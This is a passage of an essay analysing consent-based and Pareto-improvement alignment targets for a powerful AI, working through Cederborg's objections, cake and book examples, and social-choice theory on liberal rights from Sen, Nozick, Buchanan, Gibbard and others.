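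This leaves a small gap, since somebody might want a change that improves nobody's life, such as saving a rare beetle. Cederborg closes it by supposing that Gregg and Jeff also object to the existence of a powerful AI that neglects its duty to punish heretics. They would then object even to an AI that only saved the beetle.

The argument assumes that Gregg and Jeff would both refuse any compensation, even more influence over the far future. If Gregg would tolerate clean water for heretics in exchange for a palace, the planners could offer him one. But Jeff considers Gregg a heretic, so he would veto the palace because it would improve Gregg's life. The argument therefore only needs Jeff to refuse all compensation, as long as the only way to compensate Gregg is to make his life better.

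Cederborg later gave a simpler version. Bob would rather have no superintelligence than one that lets Dave go unpunished, and Dave would rather have no superintelligence than be punished by one. Any plan either punishes Dave or doesn't, so one of them always objects.

Objectors who wish nobody harm can also block every plan. In another of Cederborg's examples, builders in ancient Egypt took the stones of a Middle Kingdom temple to make a New Kingdom temple, which later fell into ruin. Intef believes that any AI with the power to do so must use the stones to rebuild the older temple. Ahmose believes it must rebuild the newer one. Each would rather have no superintelligence than one that fails in this duty, so together they block every plan, even though most people would happily accept either temple.

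Davidad's original wording offers some defence. He asked only for plans "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements, and a plan that helps eight billion people and displeases two is surely close. But he would then need to measure closeness, such as by counting the objectors or judging how much they mind, and the rule would no longer give everyone a veto.

Davidad also wanted plans to improve people's situations both "by their own lights", meaning by their own preferences, and in terms of well-being. Clean water for a village doesn't harm Gregg's health or income, so he has no objection based on his well-being. But davidad asked for plans to meet both standards, and Gregg can still object based on his preferences.

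### Twenty cakes

A commenter who debated Cederborg doubted that fanatics would block every deal. In their example, nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each, and a button can produce up to 20 more. The heretics care about their own cakes and about not being tortured. The fanatic likes getting cake and seeing the heretics suffer, and he dislikes a heretic getting a cake as much as he likes getting one himself.

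If the new cakes are split equally, everybody gets two. The fanatic gains 2 and loses 18 because of the heretics' cakes, so he vetoes the split. Giving him 11 cakes and each heretic one is a Pareto improvement, because each heretic gains 1, the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2, and nobody is tortured.

Davidad's procedure leads to exactly this division. If the fanatic wins the lottery, he takes all 20 cakes, which leaves the heretics no worse off than before. If a heretic wins, he takes 10 for himself and has to give the fanatic the other 10 to make up for it. Each of the ten people has an equal chance of winning, so the averages are:

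- Fanatic: (1/10 × 20) + (9/10 × 10) = 11 cakes
- Each heretic: 1/10 × 10 = 1 cake

No other division would make anybody better off than these averages without making somebody else worse off, so bargaining changes nothing.

If the fanatic cared only about his own cakes, the same procedure would give everybody two. He gets nine extra cakes because he minds other people having any, and he would get still more if he minded more:

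| How much the fanatic minds a heretic getting a cake | Fanatic's cakes | Each heretic's cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 | 2 |
| As much as he likes getting one | 11 | 1 |
| Three times as much | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| Nine times as much | 18.2 | 0.2 |

The cake deal avoids deadlock, but it compensates the fanatic for a preference about other people's lives, much as the owner of the white wall had to pay her neighbour to accept pink.

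The deal also depends on there being only one fanatic. Suppose one of the nine heretics is really a second fanatic, with the same tastes, who regards the other nine people as heretics. Let a and b be the numbers of new cakes the two fanatics get, and h the total for the other eight people. Neither fanatic is worse off only if:

a ≥ b + h and b ≥ a + h

Adding these together gives 0 ≥ 2h, so the other eight get nothing. The two fanatics must then get the same number of cakes, and each one's annoyance at the other's cakes cancels out his pleasure in his own. Nobody gains, so there is no Pareto improvement. If cakes are all anyone has to offer, Gregg and Jeff can block every improvement without being immovable, as long as each minds a heretic getting a cake as much as he likes getting one himself.

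The commenter thought that most people's spite was weaker than this, because fanatics and heretics already trade with each other. That is good evidence about most people, but very few people are needed to make a consent rule fail. The commenter also cited a survey in which more than 16 per cent of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Far fewer would probably give up a real benefit to hurt someone, since agreeing with a survey statement requires no sacrifice.

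Cederborg answered that Bob thinks an AI that fails to punish Dave is unethical, and that no later good deed would change that, just as a murderer remains a murderer whatever he does afterwards. The commenter eventually accepted that Bob would rule out every Pareto improvement on a world without superintelligence, and suggested a baseline in which the AI exists but does nothing, so that Bob could no longer object merely to its existence. Cederborg replied that somebody else might accept an AI that never acts, but object as soon as it did anything other than punish heretics.

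### When failed talks can lead to torture

Cederborg had earlier found a different problem in the parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition. In that version, each person has a delegate who knows what the person would want on reflection. The delegates negotiate over what the AI should do, and they must act as if a random draw would decide between their votes, although no draw takes place. This rule gives a majority a reason to compromise. Without the rule, a 51 per cent majority that agreed on everything could do whatever it liked to the other 49 per cent.

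But a delegate can vote for anything, including the torture of everyone else. In his 2023 warning on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Cederborg with this objection and illustrates it with numbers. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, hell is worth −100 and nothing at all is worth 0, the most that other people can expect from the draw is:

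(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01

They would do slightly better to let the 1 per cent have the entire future, provided they were left alone. In Cederborg's own example, which is worse, the fanatics demand a lesser punishment for the heretics, and the heretics' delegates agree because they fear a small chance of the greatest punishment a superintelligence could devise.

Davidad's restriction to Pareto improvements removes this threat. If the talks fail, the lottery winner can't choose anything that makes others worse off than they would be without superintelligence. At most, Gregg can stop others from benefiting.

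The two problems also differ in how many fanatics they require. Another commenter replied that true fanatics are rare, and that people who favour eternal torture are confused and would change their minds on reflection. Rarity weakens the threat in the parliamentary version. If only one person in a million wanted to create hell, hell would have to be about a million times as bad as heaven is good for the threat to work equally well. But rarity doesn't weaken a veto, because one person's objection is enough however many people there are.

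Leaving the fanatics out when deciding what counts as a Pareto improvement would break the deadlock, but leaving people out can also bring the harm back. Suppose the rule counts only the preferences of a fanatic who regards half the population as heretics and an altruist who wants the average life to be as good as possible. In a population of ten, a plan that makes the five non-heretics better off by 10 each and the five heretics worse off by 4 each raises the average by 3. The fanatic and the altruist both approve, so the plan passes, even though the heretics would veto it if they were counted.

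### Preferences about Steve

Cederborg's remedy restricts which preferences count without excluding anyone. The AI takes a preference about a person, say Steve, into account only if the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI using it. Everyone gets the same protection. Cederborg proposed this as a change to the parliamentary version and later recommended the same kind of protection for davidad's proposal.

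In the cake example, the fanatic's dislike of heretics getting cake is about the heretics. It doesn't express concern for them, and they wouldn't approve of its use, so the AI ignores it and everybody gets two cakes. The rule also removes the cycle from Sen's book example if neither man approves of the other's nosy preference. Once the AI ignores those preferences, Prude cares only about not reading the book himself, and Lewd only about reading it himself. "Lewd reads" then suits them both and is also what they would get by exercising their rights.

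In 2025 Cederborg used a similar private choice to argue that this protection is incompatible with any AI whose goal is to do what a group wants. Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everybody else wants him to change, and they all agree about everything else. An AI that did what the group wanted would alter Dave's personality, whereas one that followed Cederborg's rule would leave him alone. Davidad's baseline would protect Dave too, because altering him is not a Pareto improvement. But if Dave wanted the AI's help to take up a new habit that annoyed people, they could block it under davidad's rule, while under Cederborg's their annoyance would not count.

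Under this rule, Steve can stop other people's preferences about him from counting by withholding his approval. This differs from a veto over outcomes, because excluding those preferences may lead to a change as easily as it prevents one. Cederborg argues that everyone can have this power without contradiction, because it determines which preferences the AI adopts, not which outcomes it must bring about.

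The exception for well-being is a weakness. Prude may want to keep the book from Lewd because he sincerely believes it will corrupt Lewd. That is concern for Lewd's well-being, so the AI would count it even if Lewd objected. Mill's principle would not let Prude interfere for Lewd's own good.

It is also hard to say what a preference is "about". The neighbour who hates pink can say his preference is about the view from his own window, not the owner. If the AI accepts that, the rule doesn't protect the owner. Graham's point about nosy preferences applies too, since the AI can't classify the neighbour's preference without knowing who is entitled to choose the colour.

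Bob's preference is just as hard to classify. He says he objects to an unethical AI, but he considers it unethical only because it leaves Dave unpunished. Cederborg points out that filtering out spite would not remove such an objection. Cederborg's own rule removes it only if the AI treats the objection as a preference about Dave.

The rule would not stop Intef and Ahmose from blocking every plan under davidad's baseline, because their preferences are about stones. Cederborg describes this kind of protection as necessary but far from sufficient, and admits that many borderline cases remain. It could stop people from gaining by their hostility to others, but a unanimity requirement would still produce deadlock over things that belong to nobody in particular.

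### Doubts that anyone will build such an AI

Cederborg and Chi, in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, argue that it is dangerous to leave problems like these unstudied. An *alignment target* is the goal that developers try to give a powerful, autonomous AI. Cederborg and Chi knew of no research project dedicated to analysing such targets. Chi, who mainly helped make the text clearer, disagrees with some details.

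One critic thought the analysis was worthwhile but aimed at the wrong systems. The critic argued that the people who build the first very capable AI will probably make it follow instructions, and that they would want it to serve their own goals rather than everyone's. Cederborg answered that whoever controls such an AI might later use it to build one that acts for all of humanity.

Another critic pointed out that a powerful state will accept an agreement only if it expects to do better than by acting alone. This is a problem for davidad's baseline too. A government that believes it can build its own superintelligence will compare any plan with the world in which it does so, and may see a plan as a loss even if it improves on a world without superintelligence.

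A third critic suggested excluding fanatics, since hardly anybody would defend them. The critic admitted that excluding people makes it harder for everyone else to agree on a target, and that they might go to war over it. Cederborg replied that excluding fanatics would not solve the underlying problem either, because Steve would still have no say over which of the remaining people's preferences about him the AI adopted.

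## Rights settled before anyone is asked

Cederborg's rule protects private choices by ignoring some of people's preferences. Several philosophers and economists would leave the preferences as they are and instead exclude private choices from collective decisions, so that society neither ranks them nor asks everyone to consent to them. Prude may hate the thought of Lewd reading *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but on this view neither Prude nor society gets to decide what Lewd reads.

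### What remains after people exercise their rights

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick replied briefly to Sen's theorem. He thought the problem came from treating a right as the power to settle how society ranks two outcomes. In his account, people first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. If someone with a right to live in either New York or Massachusetts picks Massachusetts, society can no longer choose any option in which she lives in New York.

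In the book example, each man may read or not read. Prude declines, which rules out "Prude reads". Lewd wants to read, which rules out "no one reads". That leaves "Lewd reads", and society has nothing more to decide. Nozick had allowed for this, adding "if there are any choices left to make!" The outcome is not Pareto-efficient, because both men prefer "Prude reads". But there is no cycle, because their shared preference counts only in choosing among the remaining options, and "Prude reads" isn't one of them.

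Nozick also considered the reverse order, in which society ranks the outcomes first and people exercise their rights within the result. If society settled on "Prude reads", Prude would still want to put the book down, and somebody would have to keep stopping him.

Nozick requires rights to be *co-possible*, meaning that everyone can exercise theirs at once. Strictly speaking, Sen's example fails this test, because two people can't both read the only copy. *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu 2006) likewise treats a single copy as a problem of allocating goods, which the two men can't solve by deciding separately. So either there must be two copies or somebody must own the book. With two copies, only Lewd reads, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. If Prude owns the only copy, he leaves it unread, and that outcome is efficient because it is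 his favourite. If Lewd owns it, he reads it unless they make a deal.

Buchanan reached a similar view in 1975, in a talk at Virginia Tech. According to Kliemt, in *Buchanan as a Classical Liberal*, the audience thought he had missed the point entirely, which discouraged him from publishing. A copy he gave to a graduate student eventually reached Sen, who often mentioned the argument in order to reject it. The paper finally appeared in 1996 as *An Ambiguity in Sen's Alleged Proof of the Impossibility of a Pareto Liberal*.

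The ambiguity is between choosing an action and choosing an outcome. "Lewd reads and Prude doesn't" describes what two people do, so neither can choose it alone. Lewd can choose only to pick up the book, and Prude only to leave it alone. Anyone who could choose the whole outcome would be a dictator, and two people in the same society can't both be dictators. Under Buchanan's account, the men again end up with "Lewd reads", which is inefficient. Buchanan accepted this because, as Kliemt explains, he regarded whatever results from people's permitted actions as legitimate unless they themselves agree to change it.

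Kliemt thinks Buchanan was right about institutions, because a constitution can give each person their own set of permitted actions without contradiction. But he thinks Buchanan was wrong about values. A liberal may also want to judge which outcomes are better, and to let each person's right settle part of that judgement. Such judgements can still conflict, and they are the subject of Sen's theorem.

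### Two people choosing shirts

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) formalized the idea that rights are permitted actions, and gave a counterexample to Sen's definition of rights. They represent rights by a *game form*, which specifies the moves open to each person and the outcome of every combination of moves, but not anyone's preferences.

In their counterexample, which Pattanaik and Xu retell, two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. Call them Dora, who likes the two of them to match, and Emil, who likes them to differ:

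| | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| First | Both white | Dora white, Emil blue |
| Second | Both blue | Dora blue, Emil white |
| Third | Dora white, Emil blue | Both white |
| Fourth | Dora blue, Emil white | Both blue |

Neither knows what the other prefers, so each cautiously picks the shirt whose worst outcome is less bad. Both choose white, because the worst it can bring them is their third choice, while blue risks their fourth.

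Emil would rather have worn blue while Dora wore white than have them both wear white. If he is decisive between those two outcomes, society must not end up with both in white when the outcome he prefers was available. Under Sen's definition, Emil's right has therefore been violated, even though he chose his own shirt and nobody interfered. Pattanaik and Xu note that the definition works better when everything else is already settled. If Dora owned only a white shirt and Emil knew it, he would choose blue and get the outcome he was entitled to.

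Dora's and Emil's preferences also show that rights can conflict without any help from the Pareto principle. Let each be decisive between any two outcomes that differ only in their own shirt. The social ranking then runs in a circle:

1. "Both white" is better than "Dora blue, Emil white", because Dora prefers it.
2. "Dora blue, Emil white" is better than "both blue", because Emil prefers it.
3. "Both blue" is better than "Dora white, Emil blue", because Dora prefers it.
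4. "Dora white, Emil blue" is better than "both white", because Emil prefers it.

Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, credits Gibbard and the economist Farrell with showing that when the pairs of outcomes covered by rights form a loop like this, the rights always conflict for some set of preferences. The same rights do not conflict when they are treated as permitted moves, because Dora and Emil each put on a shirt and some outcome results.

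If Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book, each is permitted to read it or not. Only Lewd reads it, so this theory gives the same inefficient outcome as Nozick's and Buchanan's.

### Rights that give way

Gibbard wanted to keep efficiency, and in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974) he first tried counting a right only when its holder's preference is unconditional. This ends the cycle over shirts, since the colour Dora wants depends on what Emil wears, and vice versa. It doesn't help in the case with two copies of the book, because Prude would rather not read his copy whether or not Lewd reads the other.

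Gibbard's solution was to let a right give way when insisting on it would do its holder no good. Insisting may set off a chain of further changes, each of which either follows from somebody else's right or has everyone's support. If the chain can lead to something that the holder likes no better than conceding at the start, the right lapses. With a single copy of the book, the reasoning goes like this:

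- Prude has a right to "no one reads" over "Prude reads". If he insists on it, Lewd can use his own right to move to "Lewd reads", which Prude likes less than reading the book himself. Prude's right gives way.
- Lewd has a right to "Lewd reads" over "no one reads". Since "no one reads" is his last choice, no chain can leave him worse off than conceding would. His right stands.

Lewd may insist on reading the book rather than leaving it unread, but Prude may not refuse to read it if Lewd would then read it instead. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so Prude reads, and this outcome is Pareto efficient.

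Gibbard's rule never removes a right just because other people dislike how its holder uses it. In the wall example, the owner keeps her right to paint the wall pink even though all 49 neighbours object, because painting it pink doesn't lead to anything she likes less than a white wall. But the rule sets aside Prude's right on the basis of his preferences, without anyone asking whether he wants to give it up. A liberal might reply that people are free to insist on their rights even when they would do better not to.

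### Asking the person who holds the right

Prude could give up his right deliberately. That would also be consent, but he alone would need to give it, not everyone who minds.

The owner of the white wall would pay up to £100 to have it pink. Under the consent rule, she has to pay her neighbour at least £60 to accept the change. If the colour is her right, he has to pay her at least £100 to keep the wall white. Assuming that he would pay no more than £60 to avoid pink, the wall turns pink either way, but she keeps her money if the colour is her right. If avoiding pink were worth £150 to him instead, the wall would stay white either way, but he would have to pay her at least £100 if the colour were her right.

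Schwartz applies this to the book. In *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice*, he imagines that Lewd owns the only surviving copy and sells it to Prude, who keeps it locked up and unread. With invented values in pounds:

| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| No one reads | 100 | 0 |
| Prude reads | 20 | 60 |
| Lewd reads | 0 | 50 |
| Prude buys the book for £70 and locks it up | 30 | 70 |

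Both men are better off with the sale than if either of them reads the book. The sale also avoids the question of whether a liberal state should enforce a promise about reading, because it includes no such promise and only makes Prude the book's owner.

But the sale works only because there is no other copy. In Schwartz's example, a revived Inquisition has burned the rest. If a bookshop sold the novel for £5, Lewd could take Prude's £70 and buy another. Prude would then have to buy a promise after all, and somebody would have to enforce it.

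Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, describes a widely held *principle of free contract*, under which the government should not stop adults from making a voluntary agreement that has no bad effects on others. Basu finds the principle full of ambiguities, starting with what "voluntary" means. "Bad effects on others" is also unclear. If Prude's sister can't bear the thought of that book in the family, and her distress counts as a bad effect, the principle no longer protects the sale.

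### The conflict that remains

Prude and Lewd may never make a deal, because they don't trust each other or can't agree on a price. Respecting their rights then leaves them with one outcome when both would prefer another. *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2008) stresses that redefining rights as permitted moves was never meant to prevent this, and that other economists have proved several versions of Sen's impossibility for game forms. *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes* (Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, 1997) works out which games produce the conflict.

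Redefining rights therefore removes the contradiction, but a society must still either let both men exercise their rights and accept an inefficient result, or insist on efficiency and make Prude read.

List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, shows that the philosopher Philip Pettit's *republican* account of freedom also conflicts with the Pareto principle. On this account, a person is free only if nobody has arbitrary power to interfere with her, so an owner whose neighbours could stop her from painting is unfree even if they all happen to like pink. List adds that republicans can't easily avoid the conflict by assuming that people lack the preferences that cause it.

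Sen did not accept that game forms had replaced his approach. In a 1992 reply that Suzumura and Yoshihara quote, he wrote that "we must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'." He thought the important question was which moves society permits and why.

Suzumura and Yoshihara illustrate this with a smoker and a non-smoker who share a train compartment. The smoker most wants to smoke alone, then to smoke with the other passenger there, and least wants to go without. The non-smoker's first choice is clean air. Failing that, he would rather leave than sit in the smoke. The train company can choose between two rules:

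| Rule | What the smoker may do | What the non-smoker may do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free smoking | Smoke or not | Stay or leave | The smoker smokes and the other leaves |
| Clean air | Smoke only with permission | Give or refuse permission | Nobody smokes and both stay |

Both rules are valid game forms, and the clean-air rule is a consent rule for two people. Both results are efficient, since each is somebody's favourite. To choose between the rules, the company has to consider something else, such as how smoke affects people's lungs. This supports Sen, because a theory of permitted moves can describe a right to paint your own wall and a neighbour's right to forbid it equally well.

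Sen also complained that such theories are inflexible because they rule out trading one violation of rights against another. An official could not, for example, violate one person's minor right to prevent several serious violations. Sugden (1993), in *Rights*, answers that this restriction makes sense if rights matter for contractarian reasons, that is, as terms on which people could agree to live together.

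In 1976, Sen proposed his own solution, which was to restrict the Pareto principle. In Suzumura's reconstruction, people's rights first settle some rankings. In the book example, they put "Lewd reads" above "no one reads" and "no one reads" above "Prude reads". A *liberal* wants society to count only those of his preferences that fit with these rankings. If Lewd is a liberal, he still enjoys the idea of Prude reading the book, but he doesn't want that preference to count. Without it, there is no unanimous case for "Prude reads", so Lewd reads.

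Sen's solution needs only one liberal, because a single missing preference breaks unanimity. It does nothing for a society where everyone wants their nosy preferences to count. Schwartz quotes Sen as placing his hopes for freedom in "developing values and preferences that respect each other's privacy and personal choices." Under Cederborg's rule, by contrast, the AI discards nosy preferences whether or not their holders agree.

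### An AI that asks only the right-holder

An abstaining AI could give each person a protected sphere and ask for everyone's consent only on matters outside it. If Ana wanted green hair, the AI would need only her consent. If Ben asked it to book an appointment to dye her hair brown, it would still ask only Ana. If he wanted to repaint the kitchen they share, it would ask them both.

Such an AI would book the green hair and the tattoo. If each person gains 2 from their own choice and loses 1 from the other's, booking both is efficient and respects their liberty. If each gains 1 and loses 2, booking both still respects their liberty but violates the Pareto criterion, because both would be better off with no bookings.

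The AI could reduce this drawback by telling them so and offering to record an agreement to book neither. Ana and Ben could decide how long the agreement lasts and how either can leave it.

A protected sphere doesn't automatically entitle Ana to the AI's help. Pattanaik and Xu use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between *negative rights*, which oblige other people not to do certain things, and *positive rights*, which oblige them to do something. For example, a child's positive right to schooling obliges the state to provide schools. Ana's right over her hair forbids Ben from stopping her. Whether it also obliges the AI to book the appointment depends largely on whether she can get one without it.

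The AI's reason for refusing may matter too. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of an employee's right to practise any religion. The right forbids her employer to dismiss her because of her religion, but not for other reasons, so a list of permitted moves that leaves out motives fails to capture it. Similarly, if an AI turned Ana down because it doesn't handle salon bookings, she would have no complaint. But if it books everyone else's appointments and turns her down because Ben dislikes green, Ben is controlling her hair through the AI.

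Designers would also do better to define the spheres by actions than by outcomes. An AI that tried to rank outcomes by who was decisive could get stuck on Dora's and Emil's shirts, but it would have no difficulty if it were told to lay out whichever shirt each of them asked for.

### Who draws the spheres

Before the AI can do any of this, somebody has to tell it what belongs to whom. Even Sen's example, the choice to sleep on your back or your belly, can be disputed. *A Model for the Capability Approach* points out that your wife may lie awake because you snore on your back, and that a hospital nurse has good reason to care how an injured patient sleeps.

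In Nozick's theory, property rights depend on history. People are entitled to what they acquired justly or received from someone who was entitled to it. If Lewd stole the book from Prude, Lewd has no right to it, and Prude can take it back without Lewd's consent. A consent rule would leave the book with Lewd until he agreed to return it. But much property was stolen or conquered at some point in the past. Nozick recognised that his theory needed a principle for correcting past injustices, and said he knew of no thorough treatment of the subject. An AI would rarely be able to act if it first had to trace the history of every possession.

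Mueller (1996), in *Constitutional and Liberal Rights*, considers rights in a constitution that every member of the community has agreed to. These rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle, but Mueller argues that conflicts will be unlikely, and the losses small, if the drafters chose the right actions to protect. That is reassuring about ordinary cases, but because everyone must agree to the constitution, a neighbour who cares enough about wall colours can refuse to sign until it leaves the choice of colour unprotected.

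Suzumura and Yoshihara let people rank systems of rights together with the outcomes those systems produce, so the non-smoker could value the clean-air rule for its own sake as well as for the air. A democratic procedure, which doesn't require unanimity, then combines these rankings to choose the rights. They find conditions under which such a procedure selects a system that is both liberal and efficient. Outside those conditions this isn't guaranteed, and people who disagree about walls will probably also disagree about who should have the right to decide on them.

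### Rounding small harms down to nothing

Ignoring very small harms might avoid the need to draw spheres. *The Pareto axiom*, an essay on the blog Splitting Infinity, starts from the principle that society should allow anything that somebody wants and nobody disfavours. It concedes that almost every act affects someone. If you stay in to watch a film, your friends miss your company, and if you buy the last banana, the next customer goes without. The essay therefore suggests that we "round down" such harms and treat everyone as indifferent, though it defers the question of which harms are small enough.

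Disregarding slight objections would make a consent rule much more workable. If each of 1,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of objecting to a request, and 99 in every 100 objections are too slight to count, the request's chance of passing rises from 37 to 99 per cent. With a million people, though, it would be only about 0.005 per cent.

The larger problem is that small harms add up. *A Model for the Capability Approach* gives the example of a beer advertisement in a subway station, which barely affects each passenger but pays for itself because so many people see it. Smoke that costs each of a million people a penny a day does £10,000 of damage daily, and rounding each person's loss down to zero would ignore all of it.

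Adding up the harms before rounding would stop the factory's smoke, but it could also stop the owner of the wall from painting it pink. If the limit were £1 in total and each of her 49 neighbours minded pink by 10p, their objections would come to £4.90 and block her. With a limit of £1 per person, she could paint, but the factory could also keep smoking, and one neighbour who minded pink by £60 could still stop her. No limit based only on the size of the harm will both stop the factory and always let her paint, because strong distaste can outweigh slight damage.
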